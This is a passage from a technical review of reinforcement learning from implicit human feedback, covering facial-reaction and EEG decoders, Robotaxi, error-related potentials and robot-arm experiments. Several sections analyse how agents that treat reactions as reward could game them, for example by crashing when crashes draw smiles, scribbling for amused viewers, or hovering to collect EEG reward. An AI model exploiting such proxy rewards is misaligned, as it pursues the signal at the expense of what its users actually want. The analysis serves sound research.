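Stewardson and Sambrook then compared both conditions in the same 45 people. In some blocks, a symbol announced either a win of two pence or no win, and in others, either a burst of unpleasant noise or silence. Participants either only watched the symbols or first chose between two keys, one of which gave the better symbol 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. When they chose, bad news moved the voltage in the same direction whether it meant noise or no money, as a value signal should. When they only watched,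 the responses to noise and money differed. Under the salience account, the response to noise should have reversed, but it did not do so significantly. Stewardson and Sambrook argue that signed prediction error dominates when people act, and that a weaker and slightly earlier response to salience may be present in both conditions.

This is a problem for reaction decoders, because people who watch a robot don't act. But unlike a participant waiting for a symbol, they can see the robot choose and can judge the choice. Marco-Pallarés and colleagues' paired gambling experiment suggests that value still affects the response when people only watch. The same wins and losses produced opposite responses in watchers depending on whether the watchers gained or lost money from them, which is hard to explain if the response tracks only how noticeable an event is. Money is a weaker test than pain, however,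 because people may register a loss only as the absence of a gain.

Instructions also affect the response. Stewardson and Sambrook describe an experiment in which the response to monetary losses reversed when people were told to focus on predicting outcomes accurately, and returned when they were told to focus on reward. Observers trying to guess a robot's next move may therefore produce a different signal from those hoping it succeeds. EMPATHIC's payments encourage observers to hope for success, but people watching a new robot at home may well be trying to guess what it will do.

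*Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing* (Hoy, Steiner and Knight, 2021) gives another reason why these results are hard to interpret. The 32 participants watched lights move around a circle and pressed a button when they thought the lights would complete it. The program kept adjusting how precisely timed the press had to be, so that people succeeded about 83 per cent of the time in easy blocks and 18 per cent in hard ones. This made losses surprising in easy blocks and wins surprising in hard ones.

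For each trial, Hoy and colleagues estimated the expected value, the signed prediction error and its size, and tested which of them predicted the EEG. When they analysed wins and losses together, the voltage about 216 milliseconds after feedback seemed to follow the signed prediction error. Analysing them separately showed that this effect came from two overlapping responses. One grew with the size of the error after losses and was strongest at the front of the head. The other grew with the size of the error after wins and was strongest further back.

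James Cavanagh and Holroyd, who helped devise the original theory, now take a related view in *The Reward Positivity Signals a Goal Prediction Error*. They argue that the reward positivity responds selectively to better-than-expected outcomes and is added to a background signal that good and bad outcomes both produce.

A decoder that receives both responses can still recover the sign from such a mixture, because each response occurs mainly after one kind of outcome. But the strength of each response would indicate how surprising the outcome was rather than how much it was worth. Faces could work the same way, with frowns and nods that grow with unwelcome and welcome surprises, respectively. Such a decoder would look accurate when tested on telling good outcomes from bad, and its errors would appear only when good events became routine.

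### Why reactions fade

REACT, a pair of datasets by Candon and colleagues, shows how people's reactions to a robot change over a session. In the first dataset, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders alongside Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each player mostly fought the enemies on one side of the screen. In the first two games, the robot's spaceship stayed on its own side. In games 3 and 4, it visited the human's side three times to help, and in games 5 and 6, it came over once, after clearing its own side.

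Candon and colleagues added up the activation of facial action units during each visit as a rough measure of how expressive people were. Faces were more expressive during every visit in games 3 and 4 than in the visits in games 5 and 6. They were also more expressive during the first visit of game 3 than during the third visit of game 4, although the robot followed the same strategy in both.

The second dataset comes from the robot photography sessions that Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues used to study self-annotation. There were 40 participants, and the robot performed four actions before each of six photographs. Expressiveness declined slightly over the session, although the trend explained little of the variation. It tended to rise within each group of four actions.

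Surprise could explain the overall decline, since people learn what a robot is likely to do. Novelty could also explain it, since someone who has never met a talking robot may find it exciting even when she can predict its next remark. Or people may have been tired, since the games took about 35 minutes and the photography session took 45 minutes to an hour.

The data don't clearly favour one explanation. If surprise were the main cause, the change of strategy in game 5 should have revived people's reactions, but the late visits in games 5 and 6 drew the weakest expressions. However, players may have cared less about a visit at the end of a game than about one in the middle. In the photography task, the robot chose its actions partly at random, so people could not predict them exactly, yet their reactions still weakened. That slightly favours novelty or fatigue, though people can get used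 to jokes in general without knowing which one is coming.

The rise before each photograph is evidence against steady tiredness as the explanation, but participants knew the robot was about to take their picture and may have been preparing their faces. Smiles and frowns also both increase the sum of action units, so the measure cannot distinguish a signed prediction error from surprise.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Shorter sessions or breaks would help against fatigue, and a period of familiarisation against novelty. If expectation is responsible, the decoder needs some record of what the observer has already seen, but EMPATHIC's decoder receives only a few seconds of her reaction. Candon and colleagues recommend that future models account for the history of the interaction. Otherwise, a robot may fail to respond to reactions that have become muted but still express approval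 or disapproval.

History affects explicit feedback too. Candon and colleagues cite MacGlashan and colleagues' *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which introduced the COACH algorithm and found that the feedback people give for an action depends on the agent's current policy. Trainers may praise a clumsy agent for a modest success but give a skilled one no praise for the same success. Advantage also depends on the policy, since it measures an action against what the agent usually achieves. If people who are deliberately teaching judge actions this way, people reacting spontaneously may well do the same.

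### When a good agent seems to earn nothing

Prediction errors need not be useless as rewards. If the observer's expectations stay fixed, each $\hat V$ in the formula cancels against the one from the previous step when the errors are added up:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\delta_t = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t - \hat V(s_0)$$

The total is the return minus what the observer expected at the start. That expectation is the same for all policies that start from the same state, so the policy with the highest total also has the highest return. Potential-based reward shaping, an established way to speed up learning, relies on the same cancellation and, as Xu and colleagues note, leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

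However, the cancellation requires an estimate at every step, and EMPATHIC's decoder was trained only on pickups and collisions. Suppose an observer shows pleasure when the bus turns towards a passenger but doesn't react when it arrives. A decoder whose window starts at the pickup would give the bus almost no credit for the passenger.

The bigger problem is that observers learn. Suppose that after each pickup or collision an observer moves her expectation for the next one a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the latest outcome. Stewardson and Sambrook fitted a rule of this kind to their participants' key choices and found a median $\alpha$ of 0.5. If she starts by expecting nothing and the bus picks up a passenger every time, earning 6 each time, her prediction errors are 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on. After ten pickups the bus has earned 60, but the errors add up to slightly less than 12.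 Their total can never exceed 12, because it equals the rise in her expectation, which is at most 6, divided by $\alpha$.

With a bus that hits a parked car every time, the errors are −5, −2.5, −1.25 and so on. By the tenth event, the error is about +0.01 for the perfect bus and −0.01 for the terrible one. If the observers' faces track prediction error, they will be blank for both buses, and a decoder that treats them as evidence of reward will rate the two buses equally.

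The same observer's reactions are also misleading about improvement and decline. If the perfect bus hits one parked car after its ten pickups, her prediction error is about −11, more than twice the penalty for the crash. Her expectation then falls to about 0.5, so the next pickup produces an error of +5.5. This ordinary pickup therefore looks much more rewarding than the nine before the crash.

Occasional mistakes help by keeping the ranking of objects intact. A bus that sometimes hits cars and sometimes picks up passengers will draw positive prediction errors for passengers and negative ones for cars, so an agent can still learn which to pursue. EMPATHIC makes this comparison in Robotaxi, where the bus keeps changing its target and observers cannot form a firm expectation. Problems arise when an agent has become consistent, or when it compares the average decoded reward of two consistent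 policies.

A decoder of unsigned surprise would do worse if the agent treated strong reactions as good ones, because the agent would be rewarded for being unpredictable. A crash would bring as much reward as an equally surprising pickup.

COACH shows that part of the difficulty is how the agent uses the feedback. It treats feedback as an estimate of advantage, so positive feedback makes an action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Zero feedback leaves the policy unchanged, which is right when the agent is already doing well. An agent that treated the same zero as a reward might learn that passengers are worth nothing and try other actions. COACH would still fail to correct the terrible bus once its observer had given up on it.

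### An experiment that could decide

To find out what facial reactions measure, researchers would have to vary an event's value independently of what the observer expects. They could modify Robotaxi so that a light on the bus signals its next target and is right 80 per cent of the time. Passengers, roadblocks and parked cars would then each be expected on some occasions and unexpected on others. Observers would be paid as before. The program would leave longer gaps between events because an expression can last 12 seconds.

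Let $r$ be the reward of an event, $E$ the reward that the observer expected and $n$ the number of events she has already seen. Let $y$ be the strength of her reaction, with pleasure positive and displeasure negative. The researchers could then fit

$$y = a\,r - b\,E + c\,\lvert r - E\rvert + d\,n$$

If faces track reward, $a$ is positive and the other coefficients are close to zero. If they track signed prediction error, $a$ and $b$ are equal, because the reaction depends only on the difference $r - E$. If $b$ lies between zero and $a$, that would mean observers partly adjust to what they expect. The coefficient $c$ would capture the effect of surprise. If reactions merely weaken with time, those to good and bad events should both move towards zero, so the researchers would also have to let $a$ shrink as $n$ grows.

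Some additions to the experiment would separate the remaining explanations. If a passenger appears by luck directly in front of the bus, an observer whose face tracks prediction error should look pleased, but one whose face tracks the advantage of the bus's actions should not. To tell fatigue from novelty, the program could give some observers a rest halfway through and others a new vehicle that behaves exactly like the old one. Researchers would also need to check what observers expect. Asking a separate group would be safer, because asking the observers themselves before every event could turn the session into a guessing game and change their reactions.

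The Robotaxi recordings may already contain a first answer. The bus changed policy mid-course about 13 times per episode, so the 51 episodes should contain several hundred changes, although many happened far from any object. Researchers could compare facial reactions to pickups after a long, straight approach with reactions to pickups after a last-moment turn. The reward is +6 in both cases, so a consistent difference would mean that the reactions reflect more than reward.

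## From decoded reactions to a learned task

Premise 5 is that a noisy decoder is good enough to learn from. Whether this is true depends partly on how the agent uses the decoder's output. The agent can treat a reaction as evidence about what the observer values and then plan to achieve that. Or it can treat the reaction as its reward and look for behaviour that produces more reactions of the same kind.

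### Evidence about a goal, or the goal itself

Suppose the Robotaxi bus hits a parked car and the observer laughs. An agent that uses reactions as evidence revises its estimate of the reward for hitting parked cars, up or down depending on what laughter meant in the training data, but it gets no reward from the laugh itself. An agent that uses reactions as reward does get reward from the laugh, so it has a reason to hit more parked cars.

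Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor built an agent of the second sort in 2019. According to Cui and colleagues, the agent's model estimates how likely a person demonstrating a task would be to smile in a given situation, and the agent favours behaviour that raises this estimate. The estimate serves as an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself instead of receiving from the task. This reward was meant to improve exploration, and the agent covered more ground with fewer collisions. Smiles suited that aim because people seem to enjoy finding new places and dislike bumping into things.

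They would work much less well on a task where failures are funny. Suppose that observers smile after 70 per cent of crashes and 40 per cent of pickups. An agent that receives 1 for each smile averages 0.7 per crash and 0.4 per pickup, so it learns to crash, and a more accurate smile detector would only help it learn this sooner. A decoder trained on the same observers, with labels from the game's log, would treat a smile as 7-to-4 evidence for a crash over a pickup, so it would lower the estimated value of parked cars. The decoder avoids the mistake only if smiles still mean what they did in training.

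In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used viewers' facial expressions to guide a program that draws sketches. They first had seven people rate 30 sketches while a webcam recorded their faces. Ratings rose with amusement and contentment (correlations of 0.55 and 0.58) and fell with sadness and concentration. They then recorded 28 people looking at 334 sketches and trained a network to predict the viewers' expressions from the numbers that encode a sketch. They trained a second network to adjust those numbers so that the predicted expressions became more positive.

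In blind tests, the adjusted program's sketches produced more amusement and less sadness than the original program's, and viewers preferred them by 2,843 choices to 1,770. But one viewer smiled broadly at a sketch no better than a scribble, and others smiled at the idea of a computer drawing or at their own faces on the screen. If scribbles had amused most people, the program would have learned to scribble. Jaques and colleagues had some protection against this because they checked expressions against ratings beforehand and asked for preferences again at the end, while an agent that relies on smiles alone has neither check.

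The two uses also differ in which goals the agent can pursue. EMPATHIC's agent considers only explanations that its designers listed, each of which assigns values to passengers, roadblocks and parked cars. None of them makes a smile valuable in itself, so the agent has no reason to try to amuse the observer. However, it also could not learn the right goal if an observer did want to be amused.

### A belief over six rankings

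Cui and colleagues' agent learns with the same update that ranked the objects in the held-out episodes. It multiplies each ranking's score by the decoder's probability for the reward that the ranking assigns. After every pickup or collision, it rescales the six scores to add up to 1, and the resulting probabilities are its belief.

Suppose the bus picks up a passenger and the decoder, given the observer's face, outputs 0.5 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.2 for −5. The bus then hits a parked car, and the decoder outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the same rewards. Starting from equal probabilities of about 0.17, the belief changes as follows.

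| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | After the pickup | After the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The true ranking, in the top row, scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The six scores add up to 0.74, so its probability is 0.30/0.74, or about 0.41. The ranking with the next-highest score puts roadblocks first, because the bus has not hit one yet, so the agent has no direct evidence against them. Four such pairs of events would raise the true ranking's probability to 0.84.

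The agent follows a nearly optimal policy for whichever ranking is most probable. Here it would head for passengers, although it gives the true ranking a probability of less than half. It can therefore behave well long before it is certain. It also has to distinguish only six rankings, whereas an agent that used each decoded reaction as a reward would have to average out the noise for every situation it met.

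This efficiency depends on how much the agent already knows. It must know when it has hit something and what it hit. It must also know that the three values are +6, −1 and −5, so it could not discover that an observer cares about none of the objects. The update treats the observer's ranking as fixed and each reaction as a response only to the reward from the latest event.

The frequency of each reward in the training data matters as well. Bayes' rule calls for the probability of a face $x$ given a reward $r$, but the decoder outputs the probability of the reward given the face. The two are related by

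$$P(x \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid x)\,P(x)}{P(r)}$$

$P(x)$ is the same for all six rankings and drops out. $P(r)$ drops out only if the three rewards were about equally common in training, which was roughly true in Robotaxi because the bus pursued each kind of object equally often.

Suppose instead that 60 per cent of the training events were pickups and 20 per cent were collisions of each kind. When an observer's face is blank, the decoder has only these frequencies to go on, so it outputs 0.6 for +6 and 0.2 for −5. If the bus hits ten parked cars while the observer's face stays blank, each collision triples the weight of rankings that make parked cars worth +6 relative to those that make them worth −5. After all ten, the relative weight has grown by a factor of nearly 60,000. Dividing each output by the reward's frequency in training would prevent this.

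### Starting from the wrong belief

Cui and colleagues tested whether the update can overcome a bad starting belief. They drew decoder outputs at random from the held-out episodes and ran the update 100 times from each of six starting beliefs. One belief was uniform, and the others put extra weight on the true ranking, its reverse, or the ranking that swaps roadblocks and parked cars. Given enough events, the update recovered the true ranking in four of the six cases.

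The hardest start gave the swapped ranking a probability of 0.9 and the other five rankings 0.02 each, so the odds against the true ranking were 45 to 1. In the worked example, a pickup and a crash together favour the true ranking over the swapped one by only 2 to 1 (0.30 against 0.15), so it would take six such pairs to overturn those odds. They favour the true ranking over the reversed one by 15 to 1, so two pairs would be enough if the reversed ranking had started at 0.9. The swap is even harder to correct with real faces, because observers' gestures after −1 and −5 events were so similar. If each parked-car crash favoured −5 over −1 by a factor of 1.1, the agent would need about 40 crashes.

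Confusing the two penalties does limited harm, because both rankings put passengers first. But an agent learning live might never correct the mistake, because once the bus heads for passengers and avoids everything else, it rarely hits the objects that would show which penalty is larger. A bus that wrongly ranks roadblocks first can learn more easily, since it keeps hitting roadblocks and its observer keeps frowning. The recordings came from a bus that didn't learn, and Cui and colleagues expect live learning to go differently. They recommend starting from a uniform belief unless there is a good reason not to.

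Making the decoder's outputs count for more would speed up recovery, but also let a few misread faces move the belief further.

### Ten friends watch the bus learn

Cui and colleagues tested the update live with ten people who had not contributed to the training data. Because of the Covid-19 pandemic, the researchers recruited friends and ran the sessions in their homes. The observers weren't paid and didn't drive the bus beforehand. Each watched one episode while the program decoded their reactions, updated its belief and changed the bus's policy to match.

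The final return was positive in nine of the ten trials (p = 0.0134) and significantly higher than a random policy's in eight. The three rewards add up to zero, so a bus that hit every kind of object equally often would earn about zero.

By the end of the episode, the rankings that lead to optimal behaviour had the highest probability in seven of the ten trials. These are the two of the six rankings that put passengers first, so guessing would pick one of them a third of the time, and would succeed in seven or more of ten trials only about 2 per cent of the time. In three trials the belief had settled on those two rankings with little uncertainty.

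The bus's preference for passengers is hard to explain without the faces. The decoder receives no information about what the bus has hit, and the starting belief treats all three kinds of object alike, so nothing else in the system favours passengers over parked cars. The trial is therefore good evidence for premise 5, although it is small. At least two buses earned a positive return although their final rankings did not put passengers first, which suggests that luck also affects the return of a single 200-step episode. Friends of the researchers may also have guessed what the camera was for and exaggerated their reactions.

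The task was the easiest available for a decoder trained on Robotaxi because it had the same objects, rewards and timing. A harder task would have more than six candidate reward functions, and a household robot's designers might not be able to list them.

### Adding brain responses to a game's own reward

Xu and colleagues used error-related potentials to speed up learning in games that already had a reward. Five observers watched an agent make one move every 1.5 seconds. In Wobble, a cursor moves along a row of 20 squares to reach a target at most three squares away. In Catch, a cart moves left or right to catch a falling egg. The third game, the maze, gives a reward only at the end. The longer an agent wanders before its first win, the more it could gain from an observer who recognises a wrong turn immediately.

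In the simplest version of the method, the agent loses some reward whenever the decoder detects an error-related potential. Each observer's signals helped agents learn the maze faster. But the method required a decoded reaction to every move the agent made during training, an average of about 2,070 moves. At 1.5 seconds per move, an observer would have to watch for about 52 minutes.

The improved version collects all its reactions before training begins. A search program plays 10 or 20 complete games, mixing moves that have led to wins with moves it has rarely tried. The observer watches these games, and the decoder labels each move as right or wrong. An agent then learns from these labels, which cover only part of the maze and are sometimes mistaken.

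Xu and colleagues handle the mistakes by assuming that the observer has a standard for good moves but that it is a matter of degree. They represent it by a function $Q(s,a)$, the value of move $a$ in state $s$, and turn the values into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\alpha}\right)$$

$V(s)$ makes the probabilities of all moves in a state add up to 1. The constant $\alpha$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best move. The probability of the label "right" is $\pi$, and that of "wrong" is $1 - \pi$. The program looks for the values that make the observed labels most likely.

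Suppose the decoder labels the same move in the same state five times, four times as right and once as wrong. If we ignore labels on other moves, the likelihood is highest at $\pi = 0.8$. The one "wrong" label lowers the move's value without making the move look bad. A method that treated every label as correct would reward the move four times and punish it once.

The next step converts these values into a reward for each move. If $s'$ is the state that follows, the additional reward is

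$$r_a(s,a) = Q(s,a) + t(s) - \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + t(s')\big]$$

This is the value of the move minus the discounted value of the best move available afterwards, which leaves the part of the value that must come from the move itself. The correction $t(s)$ is needed because the labels indicate which moves are better within a state but hardly constrain whether one state is better than another. The program fits $t$ to keep the additional rewards small, using both labelled and unlabelled moves. Since $t$ depends only on the state, it doesn't change which move is best in that state.

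The additional reward also fades. In training episode $n$, the agent receives the game's own reward plus $3\exp(-n/80)$ times $r_a$. The multiplier is 3 at the start, 1.1 after 80 episodes, 0.4 after 160 and 0.02 after 400. So the observer's reactions influence the agent most while it is exploring and knows little, and a mislabelled move can't distort its goal permanently.

With 20 games labelled in advance, agents learned the maze 2.25 times faster than without brain signals. The method needed about 506 labels per observer, 75.56 per cent fewer than labelling every move during training. Collecting them takes under 13 minutes of watching. The method also outperformed the version that labelled every move, probably because that version applies each penalty as it comes and does not correct the decoder's mistakes.

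A comparison at two levels of decoding accuracy, 71 and 78 per cent, supports the claim that the design tolerates errors. For both observers, the design worked better than a network that only learned to predict the labels. That network's advantage over no feedback shrank as the labels became less accurate. Removing either $t$ or the fading multiplier slowed learning.

The decoder's errors depended partly on the kind of mistake, however. It detected about 77 per cent of mistakes in which the agent moved to a wrong square, and 72 per cent of those in which the agent stayed where it was. An agent might therefore get less help with some kinds of mistake than with others. The difference is small here, but repeated labels would not average it out.

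Explicit labels can be noisy too. Xu and colleagues asked online workers to press one key for correct moves in the maze and another for wrong ones. At one move every 1.5 seconds, the workers who responded to at least half of the moves labelled only 53 per cent of the wrong moves correctly. At one move every half-second, this fell to 22 per cent. Paid online workers may try less hard than laboratory volunteers, so this isn't a fair comparison between key presses and brain signals. But it shows that a decoder with 70 or 80 per cent accuracy need not be worse than a person labelling moves quickly by key press.

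These results support a narrower version of premise 5 than Robotaxi's live trial does. The agent always received the game's own reward for winning or losing, so reactions helped it reach a known goal sooner but didn't have to define that goal. People also didn't have to watch the agent learn. The improved method is designed that way, and even the version that labels every move must have reused recordings, because each observer's session with a game lasted less than 15 minutes.

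### Robot arms and replayed EEG

A robot arm is a harder test because it moves continuously and may take thousands of steps before it succeeds once. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm to carry a can past four obstacles to a goal. The sparse condition rewarded the arm only for success and penalised collisions. The dense condition also rewarded it for keeping close to an ideal path. The EEG condition added a weighted term, $1 - p$, to the sparse reward, where $p$ is the probability the decoder assigns to an error-related potential.

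In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts with EEG, 54 per cent with the dense reward and none with the sparse reward alone. Kim and colleagues describe the EEG and dense results as comparable, but they differ by 15 percentage points, and success varied so much between runs that the averages are imprecise. The master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* reports the same experiment, so it isn't a replication.

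Most of the twelve decoders, one for each person whose EEG was used, were 70 to 90 per cent accurate, and a few were barely better than chance. More accurate decoders generally led to higher returns, but the arm also improved with some of the weak ones. This would follow from premise 5, since a weak decoder shrinks the difference between good and bad policies without reversing it. Kim and colleagues also tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for the EEG term, and the highest weight gave the best final returns.

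*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* found a different pattern on a similar task. It trained the arm for 250,000 steps instead of 150,000 and used $0.5 - p$ as the EEG term, which is zero when the decoder is uncertain ($p = 0.5$).

| Weight of the EEG term | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
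| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

A weight of 0.3 gave the highest success rate, and with it the arm learned faster for nearly all twelve people. At 0.5 the arm succeeded less often than with no EEG, but it also had the fewest collisions. The paper's explanation is that too much feedback makes the arm overcautious, which fits the way the reward works. If the decoder gives a 30 per cent chance of error while the arm hovers safely above the table, then at a weight of 0.5 the arm receives a reward of 0.1 per step for avoiding mistakes. Over a long episode, hovering could earn more than taking the risk of reaching for the can. The problem comes from using reactions as a reward, because an agent that used the same reactions as evidence would earn nothing by hovering.

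The two experiments don't agree on a best weight, and there is no reason to expect them to. The effect of a given weight depends on how large the other rewards are, how long an episode lasts and whether the EEG term is centred on zero. Using $1 - p$ adds a positive amount to the arm's reward at every step. This doesn't change the ranking of policies when all episodes have the same length, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but in a task that ended on success, it would reward the agent for delaying. The success rates in the table also have standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45, so the difference between 0.37 and 0.33 means little.

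Both experiments replayed EEG from a public dataset, recorded years earlier while 12 people watched a real robot. The decoder received the recordings in a stream, as it would from a live observer, but the people were reacting to that robot's movements and never saw these arms learn.

That makes it unclear what the feedback refers to. For it to guide the simulated arm, a program would have to play a recorded reaction to an error when the arm made a mistake and a reaction to a correct action when it did well. Neither account explains how, or whether, the program did this. If it matched recordings to the arm's behaviour, it must already have been able to tell good movements from bad, and the EEG term was a noisy copy of a reward that the engineers could have used directly. If it played the recordings in their original order, the decoded rewards were unrelated to what the arm was doing, and any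 improvement must have another cause. Retraining the arm with the recordings in random order would help decide between these explanations.

### Reactions stored with the actions that caused them

*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) also used recordings, but paired each one with the robot action the person was watching or controlling. The dataset contains blood-flow signals from 21 people. Some watched a simulated robot arm that, by design, made about half of its moves badly, and others steered it by remote control. The learning robot trained on these recorded actions, along with a decoder's estimate of how good each one was, and otherwise practised on its own with the task's normal reward.

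The decoded estimate could be used in three parts of the learning process. Adding it to the reward made little or no difference. Using it to decide which examples the robot should replay most often helped modestly. Using it to adjust the action values, which estimate how much return each action leads to, helped most.

Santaniello and colleagues suggest that action values influence the policy most directly. The size of the adjustment, which is based on either the average reward or the average action value of the actions in each class, may be just as important. In a task where the robot receives the same reward at every step until the object reaches its goal, good and bad moves have nearly the same average reward, so an adjustment based on reward hardly distinguishes them. Their average action values can differ much more. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' method for brain responses, which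 also turned labels for moves into action values before deriving a reward.

The researchers tested the effect of decoding errors by randomly flipping a share of the decoder's outputs. As the share increased, the benefit of adjusting action values shrank and performance approached that of a robot with no brain signals, which is evidence that the signal contributed to the benefit. However, flipping half of a two-class decoder's outputs removes all the information in them, and at that level the decoder still did about as well as a three-class decoder, which beat the robot with no brain signals in most conditions with passive observers. Part of the gain may therefore come from adding typical action values to the training examples, regardless of what the brain recordings contain.

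The recordings helped most when the robot received them at the very start of training, and no longer helped if it was already succeeding in more than about 20 per cent of attempts. Early mistakes are also the easiest for an observer to recognise, so a short period of watching at the start might provide much of the benefit.

Training on recordings is practical because the robot can reuse a few minutes of someone's reactions many times. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, recording a separate two-second EEG window for each of the 150,000 training steps would have required a person to watch for 83 hours. But recordings don't capture how a learner and its observer affect each other. As a robot improves, the observer's expectations rise and her attention may wander, so a decoder that works on reactions to a clumsy robot may misinterpret reactions to a competent one. The learner will also try movements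 that nobody in the recordings saw.

Santaniello and colleagues leave live use and physical robots to future work. Of the experiments with Robotaxi, brain signals and robot arms described here, only the trial with ten friends had people react to an agent that was adapting to their reactions. It lasted 200 steps per person, which was long enough for the agent to learn the passengers' reward values but probably too short to show whether observers stop reacting once it drives well.

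## Transfer experiments: training on one task and testing on another

The decoder had been trained on the Robotaxi task, though not on reactions from the ten friends who taught the bus. Premise 6 is that the link between reaction and reward also holds on other tasks. A modest test checks whether the output of a decoder trained on one task still separates good from bad on another. A full test has an agent learn the second task from that output. Nearly all the experiments so far have been modest tests.

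### From taxis to cans

Fourteen of the 17 Robotaxi observers also watched a real robot arm that was supposed to put only aluminium cans in a recycling bin. Cui and colleagues had guided the arm by hand through the key positions of eight movements, which it then repeated using fixed motor commands. Each movement took less than 20 seconds, involved one or two objects and produced at most one reward: +2 for a can in the bin or −1 for any other object. The return was 0 if nothing went in. Each person watched seven of the eight movements. The researchers discarded a recording if the arm deviated noticeably from the planned movement, for example by failing to grasp an object.

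As in Robotaxi, the observers had all supplied training data, they only watched, and the results of the task affected their pay. But they were now watching a robot arm on a table instead of a cartoon bus, the rewards had different values, and a single action could take many seconds.

The decoder's three outputs stood for rewards of −5, −1 and +6, which don't exist in the sorting task, so Cui and colleagues removed the three-way term from the training loss and kept only the distinction between good and bad. They call the output a positivity score. They also suspected that people react to whole actions, such as picking up a bottle, which last longer than the decoder's window. So they treated each movement as one long action and averaged the score over all its frames, then over everyone who watched it.

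| Movement | Average positivity score | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Red bottle, then can | 0.163 | +2 |
| Waterloo can | 0.156 | +2 |
| White can | 0.138 | +2 |
| Red bottle | 0.107 | −1 or 0 |
| Brown box | 0.097 | −1 or 0 |
| Yellow can | 0.087 | 0 |
| Green box | 0.073 | −1 or 0 |
| White box | 0.045 | −1 or 0 |

The returns in the table follow from the kind of object and from the published statistics, on the assumption that the three highest-scoring cans all reached the bin. Kendall's tau for this ranking was 0.70 (p = 0.034). Eight movements form 28 pairs, but pairs with equal returns have no right order. A common version of tau allows for this. With $C$ pairs in the right order, $D$ in the wrong order and $N$ pairs whose returns differ,

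$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{28\,N}}$$

The reported values fit $N = 21$, with 19 pairs in the right order and 2 in the wrong order, since $17/\sqrt{28 \times 21}$ is 0.70. In both wrong pairs, an object that wrongly went into the bin ranks above a movement in which nothing did. Either the red bottle went in and ranked above the brown box and the yellow can, which did not, or the brown box went in and ranked above the yellow can and the green box.

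The three movements that put a can in the bin all scored higher than the other five, and this is the most useful distinction to get right. A random order would put those three on top only once in 56 times. Their average score is 0.15, compared with 0.08 for the others, so $p_1$ still exceeds $p_0$ by about 0.07 and premise 6 holds here on average.

The yellow can's low position may also bear on premise 4. An observer who expects to earn $2 and gets nothing may look as displeased as one who loses $1. In the highest-scoring movement, the arm turned to the red bottle before recycling a can, so the observer had reason to fear a loss before she made a gain. Both results are consistent with faces tracking signed prediction error. However, the evidence is weak, because the top movement leads the next by only 0.007 and the other result rests on one misplaced can.

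The scores are also very low. If they are read as the probability of a good event, even the best movement, at 0.163, would be a probable failure. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it would affect an agent that used the score as its reward and compared it with a fixed standard, such as 0.5. Rescaling the scores would require examples from the new task with known rewards.

Pooling scores across observers also makes the task easier. Fourteen people watching seven movements each gives at most 98 viewings, or about 12 per movement, while a household robot may have only one person watching it. Cui and colleagues plot a separate tau for each observer, but their significance test uses only the pooled scores. The observers also didn't all see the same seven movements, so a movement's average could shift because an especially cheerful observer had missed it.

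Cui and colleagues ranked eight fixed movements using the reactions of people whose faces were already in the training data, but they did not train a policy. A robot choosing among the eight could have picked the movement with the highest pooled score and recycled a can, which would have been a very simple kind of learning, but they did not try this. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

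### Brain responses in three games

Xu and colleagues tested transfer between the three games their five observers had watched. They trained a decoder on a person's EEG from one game and applied it, without retraining, to the same person's EEG from another.

The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the decoder gives a higher error score to a random recording that follows a wrong move than to a random recording that follows a correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect decoder scores 1.

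For comparison, they also trained the decoder on nine tenths of the moves in each game and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been tested. The average AUC was 0.83 in Catch, 0.89 in Maze and 0.77 in Wobble. The last column of the table shows how much of the within-game advantage over guessing remained after transfer. For Catch to Maze, for example, it is (0.81 − 0.50) / (0.89 − 0.50), or 79 per cent.

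| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | AUC when trained on the tested game | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | Maze | 0.81 | 0.89 | 79% |
| Wobble | Maze | 0.69 | 0.89 | 49% |
| Maze | Catch | 0.79 | 0.83 | 88% |
| Maze | Wobble | 0.68 | 0.77 | 67% |

All four transfers did better than chance, and those between Catch and Maze lost fairly little performance. Wobble did worse both as a source and as a target. It was also the hardest game to decode from its own data, so its recordings may contain a weaker signal. The Catch decoder's AUC of 0.81 on Maze means that it orders 81 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Xu and colleagues describe it as capturing more than 80 per cent of the variability in the Maze responses, which an AUC doesn't measure.

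This is decent evidence for premise 6, though only between similar tasks. All three games used the same people, the same equipment and the same pace of one move every 1.5 seconds. They all show simple shapes jumping between squares, so each move has a definite moment from which to measure the brain's response. The average response to an error also had a similar shape and timing in each game. The games differed in layout, goal and available moves. Going from any of them to a continuously moving robot arm would be a much larger change.

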